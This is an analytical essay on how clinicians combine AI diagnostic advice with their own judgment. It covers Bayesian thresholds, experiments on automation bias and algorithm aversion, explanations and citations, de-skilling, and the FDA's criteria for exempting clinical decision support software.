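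Amin and colleagues define overlap as the share of an AI tool's cues that the doctor already has. In their model, the tool's benefit is the value of what it adds to the doctor's knowledge, minus a penalty for how badly she combines the two. If she ignores the overlap, a weak tool with moderate overlap makes her decisions worse than they would be without it. They also argue that overlap stays roughly constant as models improve, as long as the models draw on the same kinds of information. These results come from an idealised model in which every cue is equally informative, but they give a reason to doubt that a tool's solo accuracy predicts how much it will help a specialist looking at the same picture.

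### Decision thresholds

Pauker and Kassirer worked out when a probability should lead to action in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). In the simplest case no further test is available. Let B be the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease, H the net harm of treating one who does not, and p the probability of disease. Treatment gains p × B on average and costs (1 − p) × H, so it is worthwhile when p is above

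treatment threshold = 1 / (1 + B/H)

A threshold of 60% means that H is 1.5 times B. That could be true for the man with the lump, because B is only the benefit of removing a cancer now rather than in three months, and H is the harm of an unnecessary operation.

A test is worth running only when the patient's probability of disease lies between two thresholds. Below the testing threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat, because even a positive result would not justify treatment. Above the test-treatment threshold, she should treat without testing, because even a negative result would not change her decision. If running the lung software is free and harmless, the thresholds for its flag are 20% and about 93%. For a patient whose probability is outside that range, the software's output should not change whether the doctor operates.

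An input therefore changes a decision only if it carries the probability across a threshold, whatever its share of the total evidence. Suppose the man's history, earlier scans and blood tests have already brought him to 50%. Any new finding that multiplies the odds by more than 1.5 would now lead to surgery. The flag could determine whether he has surgery even if it is the weakest of six inputs. This seriously weakens the premise that a tool leaves the clinician in control because it supplies only one of several inputs.

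Smaller steps have lower thresholds. A doctor might keep scanning any patient whose probability is above 5%. The man starts above that level, so a flag would not change whether he has another scan. An unflagged result would lower his probability to 1.3% and could end his follow-up.

The threshold also depends on how much the patient minds the harms of treatment. If the man thinks an unnecessary operation is only half as bad as his doctor assumed, his threshold falls from 60% to 43%, and the correctly combined estimate of 44% is enough to justify surgery. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) adds this weighting to the formula and adapts the model to treatments that prevent a future event. For these treatments, the threshold is the risk above which treatment is justified. It equals the harm of treatment, multiplied by the weight the patient gives it, divided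 by the proportion of events the treatment prevents. For example, if a statin prevents a quarter of heart attacks and strokes, and its side effects are as bad as a 2% chance of having one, the threshold is 0.02/0.25, or 8%. A patient whose calculator shows a 12% risk should therefore take the statin, unless they mind the side effects twice as much, which raises the threshold to 16%. Software that recommends a statin has already assumed a value for this weight.

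One weakness of the classic model is that it treats every test result as yes or no. In *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making*, Mungan shows that this leads to too little testing when a test's output is graded, because the best cut-off depends on how likely the disease was before the test. A doctor can adjust the cut-off only if the software reports a score rather than just a flag.

### What the doctor has to know about the tool

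To apply Bayes' rule, a doctor needs to know the tool's error rates among patients like the one she is diagnosing. If a patient has a 30% chance of a blocked artery, a flag from stroke software raises that to about 72% using the error rates from the 159-patient study described earlier, but to 88% using the pooled rates from the meta-analysis. A doctor who does not know which rates are closer to the true ones at her hospital cannot tell how much the flag should change her estimate.

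She also needs to know what data the tool used, so that she doesn't count the same fact twice. She can raise her estimate because the man smokes only if the lung software did not already account for his smoking. A fact missing from the software's data may outweigh its output. For example, if an old scan from another hospital shows that the lump has not changed in six years, that is strong evidence against cancer, regardless of the software's result for today's image.

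The hardest thing to know is how often the doctor and the tool make the same mistakes. Amin and colleagues note that combining the two perfectly would require knowing when they tend to agree and when each is more likely to be right. Manufacturers could not publish this information for every doctor, because it depends on the doctor as well as the product. A hospital could estimate it for its own staff if they recorded their readings before seeing the software's.

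Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) point out in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* that when people do not know how a source generates its messages, Bayes' rule gives no single correct response unless they add assumptions about the source. If a hospital gives its doctors an AI flag without information about how the system generates its flags, and tells them only to weigh it critically, there is no definite answer to how much the flag should change their diagnosis.

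### How radiologists combine AI predictions with their own

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues compared radiologists with the Bayesian standard in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (first circulated in 2023, latest version August 2026). They hired most of their 227 radiologists through teleradiology companies and recruited the rest from a Vietnamese hospital group. The radiologists assessed chest X-rays from 324 past Stanford patients. For each possible finding, they used a slider to rate its probability and said whether they would treat or follow up.

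Agarwal and colleagues varied whether radiologists had the patient's clinical history and whether they had probabilities from CheXpert, an algorithm trained on 224,316 chest X-rays that uses only the image. Beforehand, the radiologists saw the algorithm's performance figures and its output on 50 example cases. In one of the three designs, 33 radiologists assessed the same 60 patients under all four combinations, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient so that they would forget the earlier one. Most of these findings have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy as agreement with the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

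On its own, the algorithm had an AUC of 0.85 and was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. An ideal combination of its predictions and theirs would have reached an AUC of 0.88. Seeing the algorithm's predictions moved the radiologists' estimates about 18% closer to them but did not significantly improve the radiologists' average accuracy. The clinical history, by contrast, cut their average error by 4%.

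Radiologists' average performance was flat with AI because gains in some cases offset losses in others. They did better when the algorithm was confident that a finding was absent, or when they had been unsure themselves. They did worse when the algorithm gave a middling probability, or when they had been confident, and often right, that nothing was there. Extra information cannot make an ideal reasoner do worse in this way, so the radiologists were doing something wrong when they combined the AI's output with their own judgment.

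To find out what, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a version of the odds formula with two adjustable weights:

odds with AI = (AI's likelihood ratio)^b × (radiologist's own odds)^d

For a perfectly Bayesian radiologist, b (the weight on the AI's evidence) and d (the weight on her own) are both 1, and the likelihood ratio allows for what she has already seen in the image. In the best-fitting model, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI's evidence far too little weight compared with their own. Agarwal and colleagues call this automation neglect, the opposite of automation bias. In the same model, the radiologists also treated the algorithm's prediction as if it were independent of their own reading.

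In the lung example these errors happen to cancel. Treating the flag as independent evidence inflates its factor from 1.75 to 6, and a weight of 0.26 shrinks that to about 1.6. The doctor also discounts her own odds slightly and arrives at 44%, the correct answer. In other cases the errors do not cancel, because ignoring dependence can move an estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose a finding is present in 10% of patients, a radiologist who has studied the X-ray thinks it 60% likely, and the algorithm's figure is 30%. She raises her estimate because 30% looks like support when compared with 10%. But if the algorithm usually gives much higher figures for X-rays that look this suspicious to a radiologist, 30% is a reason to lower her estimate.

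Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the radiologists' reasoning led them in the wrong direction in 22.5% of cases, and that AI assistance increased their error in those cases by about 4 percentage points. They show mathematically that AI cannot make a person worse off if that person's only mistake is to underweight it, so the harm comes from the double counting. They conclude that, unless training can correct these mistakes, most cases should go either to the algorithm alone or to a radiologist who does not see its output, and few to a radiologist with AI.

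This is the best direct evidence on whether specialists weigh an AI input independently, and it suggests that they often cannot do it well, even with training material and unlimited time. However, the panel's opinion may be wrong about the patient. The algorithm also dates from 2019, and Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether the results apply to generative AI. A newer system that also reads the clinical history would reduce what radiologists contribute separately and probably increase the overlap.

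The average result also depends on the measure. Agarwal and colleagues' main analysis covers two broad findings. In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (2026) reanalysed the data for all 227 radiologists on 15 findings, scoring each assessment as right or wrong against the same panel. Accuracy rose slightly, from 90.09% without AI to 90.61% with it. Among equally accurate radiologists, those whose confidence matched their accuracy more closely gained more. This association is modest and disappears under some other measures of calibration, but it makes sense, because a doctor has to know how reliable she is to judge when to defer to the AI.

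Researchers also dispute whether two fixed weights describe what people do. Kovach and colleagues asked 377 US residents to judge from photographs whether people were over 21, then showed them an AI recommendation. Under the odds formula, advice should shift a probability most when someone is undecided, but participants moved most when the advice contradicted a firm opinion and hardly at all when it confirmed one. Two rival models predicted their answers better than the type of formula Agarwal and colleagues used. Lay people guessing ages may not behave like radiologists. The finding that AI made radiologists less accurate in some cases does not depend on the formula, but the explanation for it is less secure. How often clinicians accept right and wrong advice has to be measured separately, in experiments that control whether the advice is correct.

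### Do doctors need probabilities at all?

Many would object that nobody practises medicine this way, since clinicians seldom reason with explicit numbers. *The logic of clinical judgment* sets out a deeper version of the objection. People recognise a face or a familiar smell without being able to describe the evidence they used, and a clinician's intuition may likewise rest on experience that no explicit rule can capture.

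The objection is right that a doctor does not need to do arithmetic at the bedside. *Why clinicians are natural bayesians* (2005) argues that doctors are already expert at this kind of reasoning, whether they realise it or not. But a standard can apply to people who never calculate with it. If a doctor recommends surgery to patients whose lumps look "very likely" to be cancer, it matters how many of them have cancer. Even a hunch has a likelihood ratio, which a hospital can estimate by comparing how often a doctor has the hunch about patients who turn out to be ill with how often she has it about patients who do not.

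By that standard, doctors' unaided intuition has a poor record with ordinary tests. In *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, 553 primary care practitioners overestimated the probability of common diseases both before and after a test result. *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* found the same among 414 doctors in Istanbul. Starting with too high an estimate can be as harmful as double counting. If the doctor starts at 30% instead of 10%, the software's flag alone raises her estimate to 72%, and the man goes to surgery. However, both studies used written scenarios, and doctors who are bad at stating percentages may still make sensible decisions about patients they see in person.

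Tacit knowledge is more of a problem when the doctor has to allow for overlap between her evidence and the software's. If she cannot say what made her suspicious, she cannot tell whether the software reacted to the same thing. She can still ask herself, without using numbers, whether she would have expected the software to flag this scan given what she had already seen. If she would have expected a flag even if the lump were harmless, the flag should hardly change her view. She can answer honestly only if she formed a view before she saw the flag and somebody has told her what the software tends to flag by mistake.

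## What clinicians do when the tool is right and when it is wrong

Researchers record a doctor's diagnosis before and after she sees a tool's advice and compare both with the correct answer, because counting overrides does not show whether she weighs the advice. If she weighs it independently, as the argument for control assumes, she should change her mind much more often when the advice is right than when it is wrong.

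### Two reliance rates

The adoption rate is how often doctors switched to the advice when they were wrong at first and the advice was right. The resistance rate is how often they kept their own answer when they were right at first and the advice was wrong. Appropriate reliance would bring both rates close to 100%.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested 46 physicians from 21 countries who work in dermatology. The physicians answered each of 16 multiple-choice questions about skin disease unaided, then saw a language model's choice, with passages it cited from guidelines and a textbook, and could revise their answer. Accuracy across the 736 decisions rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians adopted correct advice in 110 of the 171 cases where only the model had been right (64.3%), and resisted wrong advice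 in 31 of the 48 cases where only they had been right (64.6%).

These physicians could partly distinguish good advice from bad. They switched to the model's answer in 64% of the cases where doing so would help them, and gave up a correct answer in 35% of the cases where the model was wrong. If they had ignored the merits of the advice, they would have switched equally often in both situations, giving up a correct answer 64% of the time when the model was wrong.

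The rise in average accuracy depends on both the tool and the physicians. Because the model was usually right, physicians had 171 chances to benefit from its advice and only 48 to be misled. If a worse tool had reversed those numbers, physicians relying on it at the same rates would have corrected about 31 answers and spoiled about 61. A hospital that knows only that accuracy rose in a trial can't tell what its doctors would do with a weaker product, or with the same product on patients it handles badly.

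### Following wrong advice

Automation bias in medicine predates language models. *Black Box Warning*, an article on the use of these models in infectious disease, cites a study of electrocardiograms that software had wrongly interpreted as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong interpretation in a quarter of the cases, and in 10% this led to unnecessary treatment with blood thinners and drugs to control the rhythm.

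Experience offers some protection against wrong AI suggestions. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms after showing them a grade that supposedly came from an AI system but was sometimes deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists graded about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were about 82% and 46%. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) treats such findings as signals that need confirmation, since they come from single or simulated studies. The groups in this experiment were also small, and the gap between 82% and 46% overstates the harm from wrong suggestions because it includes the help from correct ones.

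Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested 457 clinicians on written cases and supplied AI predictions, some of which were systematically biased. The biased predictions lowered the clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. The researchers also showed visual explanations of the predictions, which might have revealed that the model was relying on the wrong features. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Consilium* that the explanations did not eliminate the effect.

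Training does not remove the problem either. In 2025 Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. In the trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, each physician received six written cases and could consult diagnostic recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. These physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received the original recommendations. Their first-choice diagnosis was correct in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the other group.

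If the errors did no harm in the three unaltered cases, the loss in the altered ones was about twice as large as these averages suggest. Participants could choose whether to look at the advice, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Every physician in the trial had access to recommendations, so the results do not show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice. Real tools may be wrong in far fewer than half of cases, but rarer errors could be harder to catch because doctors would have less reason to look for them.

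### Shared mistakes and real patients

A doctor who agrees with a wrong suggestion may have made the same mistake without it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) describes an experiment that could distinguish such mistakes from those the suggestion caused. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to every consultation and proposed diagnoses, but the doctors could see its proposals in only some of them.

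In one small study, when the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis in 55.8% of cases, compared with 38.8% for doctors who could not see it. Most of the agreement therefore came from difficult cases that both doctors and the software got wrong, and the 17-point difference was not statistically significant. One of the study's authors works for the assistant's maker. Comparing against doctors who cannot see the suggestion is still a useful check on any experiment that counts agreement with wrong advice as following it.

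Some studies find that clinicians defer little or not at all to wrong advice. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's Department of Biomedical Informatics, describes an experiment in which physicians' accuracy held steady when they read fluent explanations of wrong answers, while other participants' accuracy fell by about 21%. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did, which fits the pattern among the radiologists.

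*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight pathologists' readings of the same cases with and without AI, at least four weeks apart. Across 5,264 pairs of readings, accuracy was 83.2% without AI and 91.7% with it, so the software's help outweighed any harm from its errors. These averages don't measure how often the pathologists adopted a wrong output, and the software may rarely have given them one.

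Trials in routine care are also more reassuring than the laboratory experiments. Automation bias includes missing what the software did not flag, and Sánchez notes that in experiments, readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI missed a cancer. In breast screening, missed cancers should appear later as interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds. A Swedish trial with 105,934 women compared AI-supported reading with the usual reading by two radiologists. With AI, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and there were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000, compared with 1.76. The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance, but there is no sign of an increase. The radiologists may still have deferred to the software in individual cases, but if so, its help in other cases more than made up for it.

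*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial of a chatbot that prepares patients for specialist appointments, tested directly whether doctors copied from the chatbot. A classifier did little better than chance at distinguishing the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who did not, so the doctors were probably not adopting the chatbot's assessments wholesale. Comparing notes in bulk would not detect a few cases in which the chatbot misled doctors.

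### Learning from patients who contradict the tool

Even a doctor who can't recognise a wrong output at the time might learn that a tool is unreliable by seeing what happens to her patients. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two experiments with a total of 223 physicians. Each physician treated 60 fictional patients with an invented disease. An AI system had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless because both groups responded to the drug in the same way.

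In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients who received the drug recovered, compared with 20% of those who did not. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with or without it. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness in each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating is the difference between the two recovery rates, 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

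| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled low sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Working drug: share of patients treated | 89% | 56% |
| Working drug: average rating (correct: 50) | 69.5 | 51 |
| Useless drug: share of patients treated | 78% | 37% |
| Useless drug: average rating (correct: 0) | 67.6 | 47.2 |

Following the labels was reasonable at first, since the physicians had no other information. But in the first experiment, the average physician treated about 17 of the 30 patients in the low-sensitivity group, and about 12 of those would have recovered, the same proportion as in the other group. The physicians still concluded that the drug worked better where the AI had predicted it would, and they withheld an effective drug from 44% of the patients in the low-sensitivity group.

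This may be partly because the labels affected which evidence the physicians collected. A physician who seldom treats "low-sensitivity" patients sees few of them recover on the drug. In both experiments, physicians who treated more of these patients also rated the drug as more effective for them. In the first experiment, physicians who trusted the AI less, or had a more negative view of AI in general, were not significantly less influenced by the labels.

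Neither experiment had a group of physicians who saw no labels. Earlier research shows that people often credit a useless treatment when most patients recover anyway, so the AI probably explains only part of the mistaken belief in the useless drug. But it does explain the difference between the two groups of patients, because only the label distinguished them. Vinas and colleagues recruited self-described doctors through an online survey platform and did not say whether anyone had validated the AI. In practice, doctors know far more about each patient, but they rarely get 60 clear results within minutes and may never find out what happened to a patient they sent home.

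### Ignoring good advice

Clinicians also make mistakes by disregarding a tool that is right. The best-known early example is *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), a trial in which fifty physicians worked through up to six written cases in an hour. All of them could use the usual reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4. Physicians with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference well within chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

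The physicians in the trial wrote their own questions to the model and may not have received the answers it gave when the researchers prompted it. Almost a third of them had never used generative AI before. The trial therefore can't show that doctors reject advice from a model that diagnoses better than they do, although many people took its result as proof of that.

A later trial, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), used the same cases and scoring system but made sure that physicians received a full analysis. It gave 70 US physicians a version of GPT-4 with special instructions. The physician pasted in the whole case, and the model produced its own assessment, listed where the two assessments agreed and differed, and criticised each proposed diagnosis. Physicians who saw the model's opinion first scored 85%, and those who gave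 their own opinion first had a final score of 82%. Physicians with only ordinary reference sources averaged 75%. The model alone scored about the same in both trials, so a more capable model does not explain the improvement.

The trial had no separate group without AI, so the 75% comes from the first answers of the physicians who later received the model's opinion. Some of their improvement could have come from thinking about the case a second time. The participants also had more experience with AI than those in the earlier trial. Even so, Everett and colleagues give good reason to think that the poor result in 2024 was partly caused by problems in how doctors and software exchanged information.

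However, Medical Economics, a trade magazine, reports that about 75% of studies on the subject find "algorithm aversion", a tendency to override algorithmic advice even after learning that it is more accurate. The effect is strongest among highly trained experts. Agarwal and colleagues similarly found that radiologists gave an algorithm's evidence about a quarter of the weight it deserved.

The same doctors can follow bad advice and ignore good advice. The dermatology physicians gave up 17 correct answers in the face of wrong advice, but they also left 61 wrong answers uncorrected when the model had the right one. From the numbers that Chanda and colleagues report, it is possible to work out how other ways of using the model would have turned out:

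| How the physicians use the model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 70.8% |
| As they did in the study | 82.6% |
| Copying its answer every time | 87.5% |
| Adopting all its correct advice and resisting all its wrong advice | 94.0% |

Using their own judgment made these physicians less accurate overall than copying the model would have. But copying would have limited them to 87.5%, while physicians who could always tell when to trust the model would have reached 94%. Having a person weigh the advice could have added those 6.5 points, but these physicians did not gain them. Other research suggests they are not unusual. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, a 2026 meta-analysis by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, clinicians with a language model did not consistently outperform the model alone.

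This evidence weakens but doesn't refute the premise that clinicians weigh a tool's output independently. Clinicians respond to the quality of advice in most experiments, and experienced clinicians respond to it better, but not reliably enough to assume that a doctor who sees a wrong output will catch it.

### Judgment first or advice first

A popular safeguard is to ask doctors to commit to a diagnosis before they see the software's. This is meant to stop them from anchoring on the software's advice, where anchoring means staying too close to the first answer they see.

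Physicians who commit to an answer before seeing AI advice can still be willing to revise it. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 50 physicians watched a video of a patient with possible heart trouble and answered four questions about what to do, then could change their answers after seeing advice from GPT-4. The patient was a white man in one version and a Black woman in the other. Average scores rose from 47% to 65% for the man and from 63% to 80% for the woman. The study used a single case and had no comparison group that reconsidered its answers without AI advice. GPT-4 was also given a written summary that named an abnormality the physicians had to find for themselves on the electrocardiogram.

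Everett and colleagues compared physicians who saw the model's opinion first with physicians who gave their own opinion first. Total scores did not differ significantly, but the trial was too small to detect a difference of a few points. On the final diagnosis and the next steps, the two scored parts that affect a patient most, physicians who saw the model's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher. After the other physicians saw the model's opinion, their scores on these two parts rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

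The model in this trial was better than the physicians, so the result does not settle the matter in favour of showing advice first. When a tool is usually right, any arrangement that makes people follow it more closely will raise their average score. A hospital also needs to know which order helps doctors catch the tool's errors. The trial could not measure this for physicians who saw the advice first, because they had no earlier answer to keep or abandon.

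The trial also found an unexpected problem with having the physician diagnose first. Physicians who did so pasted their own answers into the model together with the case, and the model's opinion then tended to resemble theirs, despite instructions to disregard their answers. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when the physician went first, but in only 3% when the model did. A doctor who receives such a second opinion may take agreement as confirmation when the model is largely repeating her own view. A simple remedy is for her to write down her diagnosis but withhold it from the model until the model has produced its own.

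### Explanations

An explanation should help a doctor catch errors if she can spot the faulty step. So far, highlighting the parts of an image that influenced the software has helped little. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, includes a careful study of 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans. An AI prediction raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a map of the influential regions raised it to 88.5%, but that gain was not statistically significant. Such a map shows which regions affected the prediction, but a surgeon still has to work out which features in those regions mattered and whether they support the diagnosis.

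Explanations in words give a doctor more to check. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each, with a scan and a short description. One group worked alone. The others received GPT-4's output as a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, as a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or as a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

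Radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone. Seeing a single diagnosis raised accuracy by 5.0 points and seeing the list raised it by 2.5, but neither gain was statistically significant. Some of the benefit of step-by-step reasoning came from better advice, because the model was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it gave a single diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues still found an advantage after adjusting for this difference. The advantage was no longer significant when they looked only at cases in which all the formats were equally right or equally wrong, but this restriction excluded many of the cases where the format could have mattered.

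When the model listed five possible diagnoses and the first was wrong, between 63% and 80% of the radiologists' answers matched it, depending on whether the accompanying explanation was correct. When the model gave a single wrong diagnosis, 25% to 31% matched, and when it gave a wrong diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning, about 30% did. The model made its errors on partly different cases in each format, and some radiologists would have reached the same wrong answer alone. Still, these results provide no evidence that listing alternatives protects doctors from a wrong first suggestion, even though a list appears to support their training to consider several diagnoses so that they don't settle on one too early.

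### Citations and warnings

Developers often attach sources to a language model's answer so that doctors can verify it. In the dermatology study, Chanda and colleagues asked the physicians to read each cited passage and judge whether it supported the model's answer, separately from whether they thought the answer was correct. The two reliance rates differed greatly depending on whether the physicians thought the passage supported the answer.

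| Physician's view of the cited passages | Adopted correct advice | Resisted wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the model's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| None supports it | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians almost always kept their own answer when no passage seemed to support the model's wrong one. When a passage did seem to support it, they gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases (65%). They switched to correct advice that seemed to have support only slightly more often, in 77% of cases. Physicians who thought a source backed the model could therefore barely distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

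A passage cited for a wrong answer can be about the right disease or drug, but it cannot prove the answer and may not contain the fact that decides the question. Checking whether a passage is relevant is much quicker than checking whether it proves the answer, and a busy doctor may check only for relevance.

The right-hand column contains only 48 decisions. Chanda and colleagues also did not assign good and bad citations at random. A physician who already doubted her answer may have been more willing both to see support in a passage and to switch, without the citation causing the change. Since every answer came with citations, the study does not show whether physicians would have done better or worse without them. The model was right much more often when physicians found support for its answer, so the citations did carry useful information overall.

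A warning about particular answers has better experimental support. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), a follow-up to their earlier trial, Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave 72 physicians trained in AI six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and again inserted serious errors into three. Half the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on standard tests, and an accuracy rating and traffic-light colour for each recommendation. The ratings were averaged from three other language models. Physicians who saw this information scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

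This experiment was randomised and half the advice was wrong, so it comes closer than the others to showing that a way of presenting advice protects doctors from errors. The physicians received the general accuracy figure and the traffic light together, so it is unclear which of them helped. The traffic light is also in effect a second opinion from three more models, so it does more than adjust a doctor's trust. Those models could probably recognise many of the errors because people had inserted them on purpose. When a model makes its own mistake on a confusing case, others trained on similar material may make it too, and the light would be green. A doctor who had learned to rely on the colours would then have even less reason to check.

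### Whether regular use weakens unaided judgment

None of these studies tested whether doctors become worse at working without a tool after using it regularly. Ethicists warn of this de-skilling, but there was little evidence from practice until Budzyń and colleagues published a study of colonoscopy in 2025.

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI software can mark suspected growths on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI before and after doctors began using it routinely. Sánchez reports that the detection rate in these examinations fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

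A before-and-after comparison can't isolate the effect of the AI. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been busier. Once a clinic has the software, the patients it examines without it may also differ from the rest. For these reasons, Sánchez classes the result as a signal, and concludes that the evidence does not establish how large or lasting such effects are. It is also unclear whether the doctors lost a skill or became used to waiting for a mark on the screen and searched less carefully when none could appear. That habit might disappear after a few weeks without the software. A stronger test would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for several months, then measure how all of them perform without it. Of the nine main studies in Sánchez's review, which covers research up to August 2026, only the colonoscopy study examines whether skills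 last.

A modest loss of unaided skill might be acceptable if the software were always available and always better. In two randomised trials of colonoscopy, software raised the detection rate by about 9 and 14 percentage points, more than the six-point fall in unaided examinations. These figures come from different hospitals, so subtracting one from the other would not give a reliable net effect, but patients could well be better off overall. Patients would be worse off if their doctor had to work without the software, or if they had a growth that the software tends to miss.

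Fading skill would also reduce a doctor's control while the software is running, because she can resist wrong advice only if she would have reached the right answer herself. In the dermatology study, the model was wrong in 92 decisions. The physicians had initially been right in 48 of these and kept their answer in 31. If their unaided success in such cases fell by a fifth, roughly the relative decline in the colonoscopy study, they would start with the right answer in about 38 cases and, at the same resistance rate, keep it in about 25. About six more of the model's errors would then reach patients, even though the physicians were no more deferential than before.

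## Which tools the law counts as support

US law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device on the ground that clinicians can check its recommendations. The experiments suggest that clinicians often check badly, so it matters a great deal which products are exempt. European law gives more weight than US law to the harm a wrong decision could do, and less to the clinician's part in making it.

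### The four US criteria

Congress created the exemption in December 2016, when the 21st Century Cures Act added section 520(o)(1)(E) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Software that qualifies is known as non-device decision support. Its developer must intend it:

1. not to acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or patterns or signals from equipment that takes measurements from the body;
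2. to display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines;
3. to support health care professionals, or give them recommendations, in preventing, diagnosing or treating disease;
4. to enable those professionals to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on them when deciding about a patient.

Software has to meet all four criteria to count as support. The first two concern its data. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document for manufacturers and FDA staff, rules out CT images, electrocardiogram traces and the stream of readings from a wearable glucose monitor. Even five successive intervals between heartbeats count as a pattern and are ruled out. The guidance allows a single blood result and a radiologist's written report. The clinician's control makes no difference,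 so software that measures a suspicious lump on a scan is a device even if a radiologist examines every image herself.

Criterion 3 (the support criterion) and criterion 4 (the review criterion) turn the argument that clinicians keep control into a legal test. Under the support criterion, the FDA expects software to "enhance, inform and/or influence" a decision without replacing or directing the clinician's judgment. This matches the premise that the tool is one input among several, because the clinician combines its recommendation with other things she knows. The review criterion matches the premise that she weighs the input independently, and the FDA says it wants clinicians to rely on their own judgment.

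However, the test applies to what the developer intends, and clinicians may not use the tool as intended. The FDA says only that some developers "may need to perform usability testing" to check whether clinicians can review the basis for a recommendation, and no criterion requires evidence that clinicians catch incorrect recommendations.

The phrase "rely primarily" also sets a lower standard than effective control. When treating the man with a lump in his lung, the doctor could rely mainly on the patient's history, scans and blood tests and still operate only because of a weak flag from the tool.

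Lawyers doubted early on that the test would work. Evans and Ossorio (2018), in *The Challenge of Regulating Clinical Decision Support Software After 21st Century Cures*, asked whether Congress had set a workable standard and whether software can produce explanations that a doctor can understand. The exemption covers only software for professionals. A program that gives recommendations to patients or their carers is a device, although the FDA has separate policies of not regulating some of these products.

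### Single answers

The FDA read the support criterion narrowly in its September 2022 guidance, reproduced in Innolitics' *FDA Guidance Clinical Decision Support Software*. It reasoned that doctors are more likely to accept an answer without considering other information when they see only one instead of a list of options. It therefore held that software that gives one diagnosis or treatment plan directs doctors instead of supporting them. It took the same view of risk scores, and even of a message that a patient "may exhibit signs" of a disease. QMR's long ranked lists would have met this part of the test easily.

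Developers complained that they had to offer a list even when only one option made clinical sense. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, adds that the FDA appeared to rely heavily on the plural "recommendations" in the statute. According to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026), the critics included Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, who feared that developers would limit what their products could do to avoid device regulation.

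In its *Letter to FDA on Clinical Decision Support* (2024), the Senate HELP Committee asked what evidence on automation bias the agency had reviewed and whether it knew of any reports of harm to patients. The question about evidence was a good one. The experiment by Spitzer and colleagues gave no sign that a list protects doctors from a wrong first suggestion, which weakens the case for lists.

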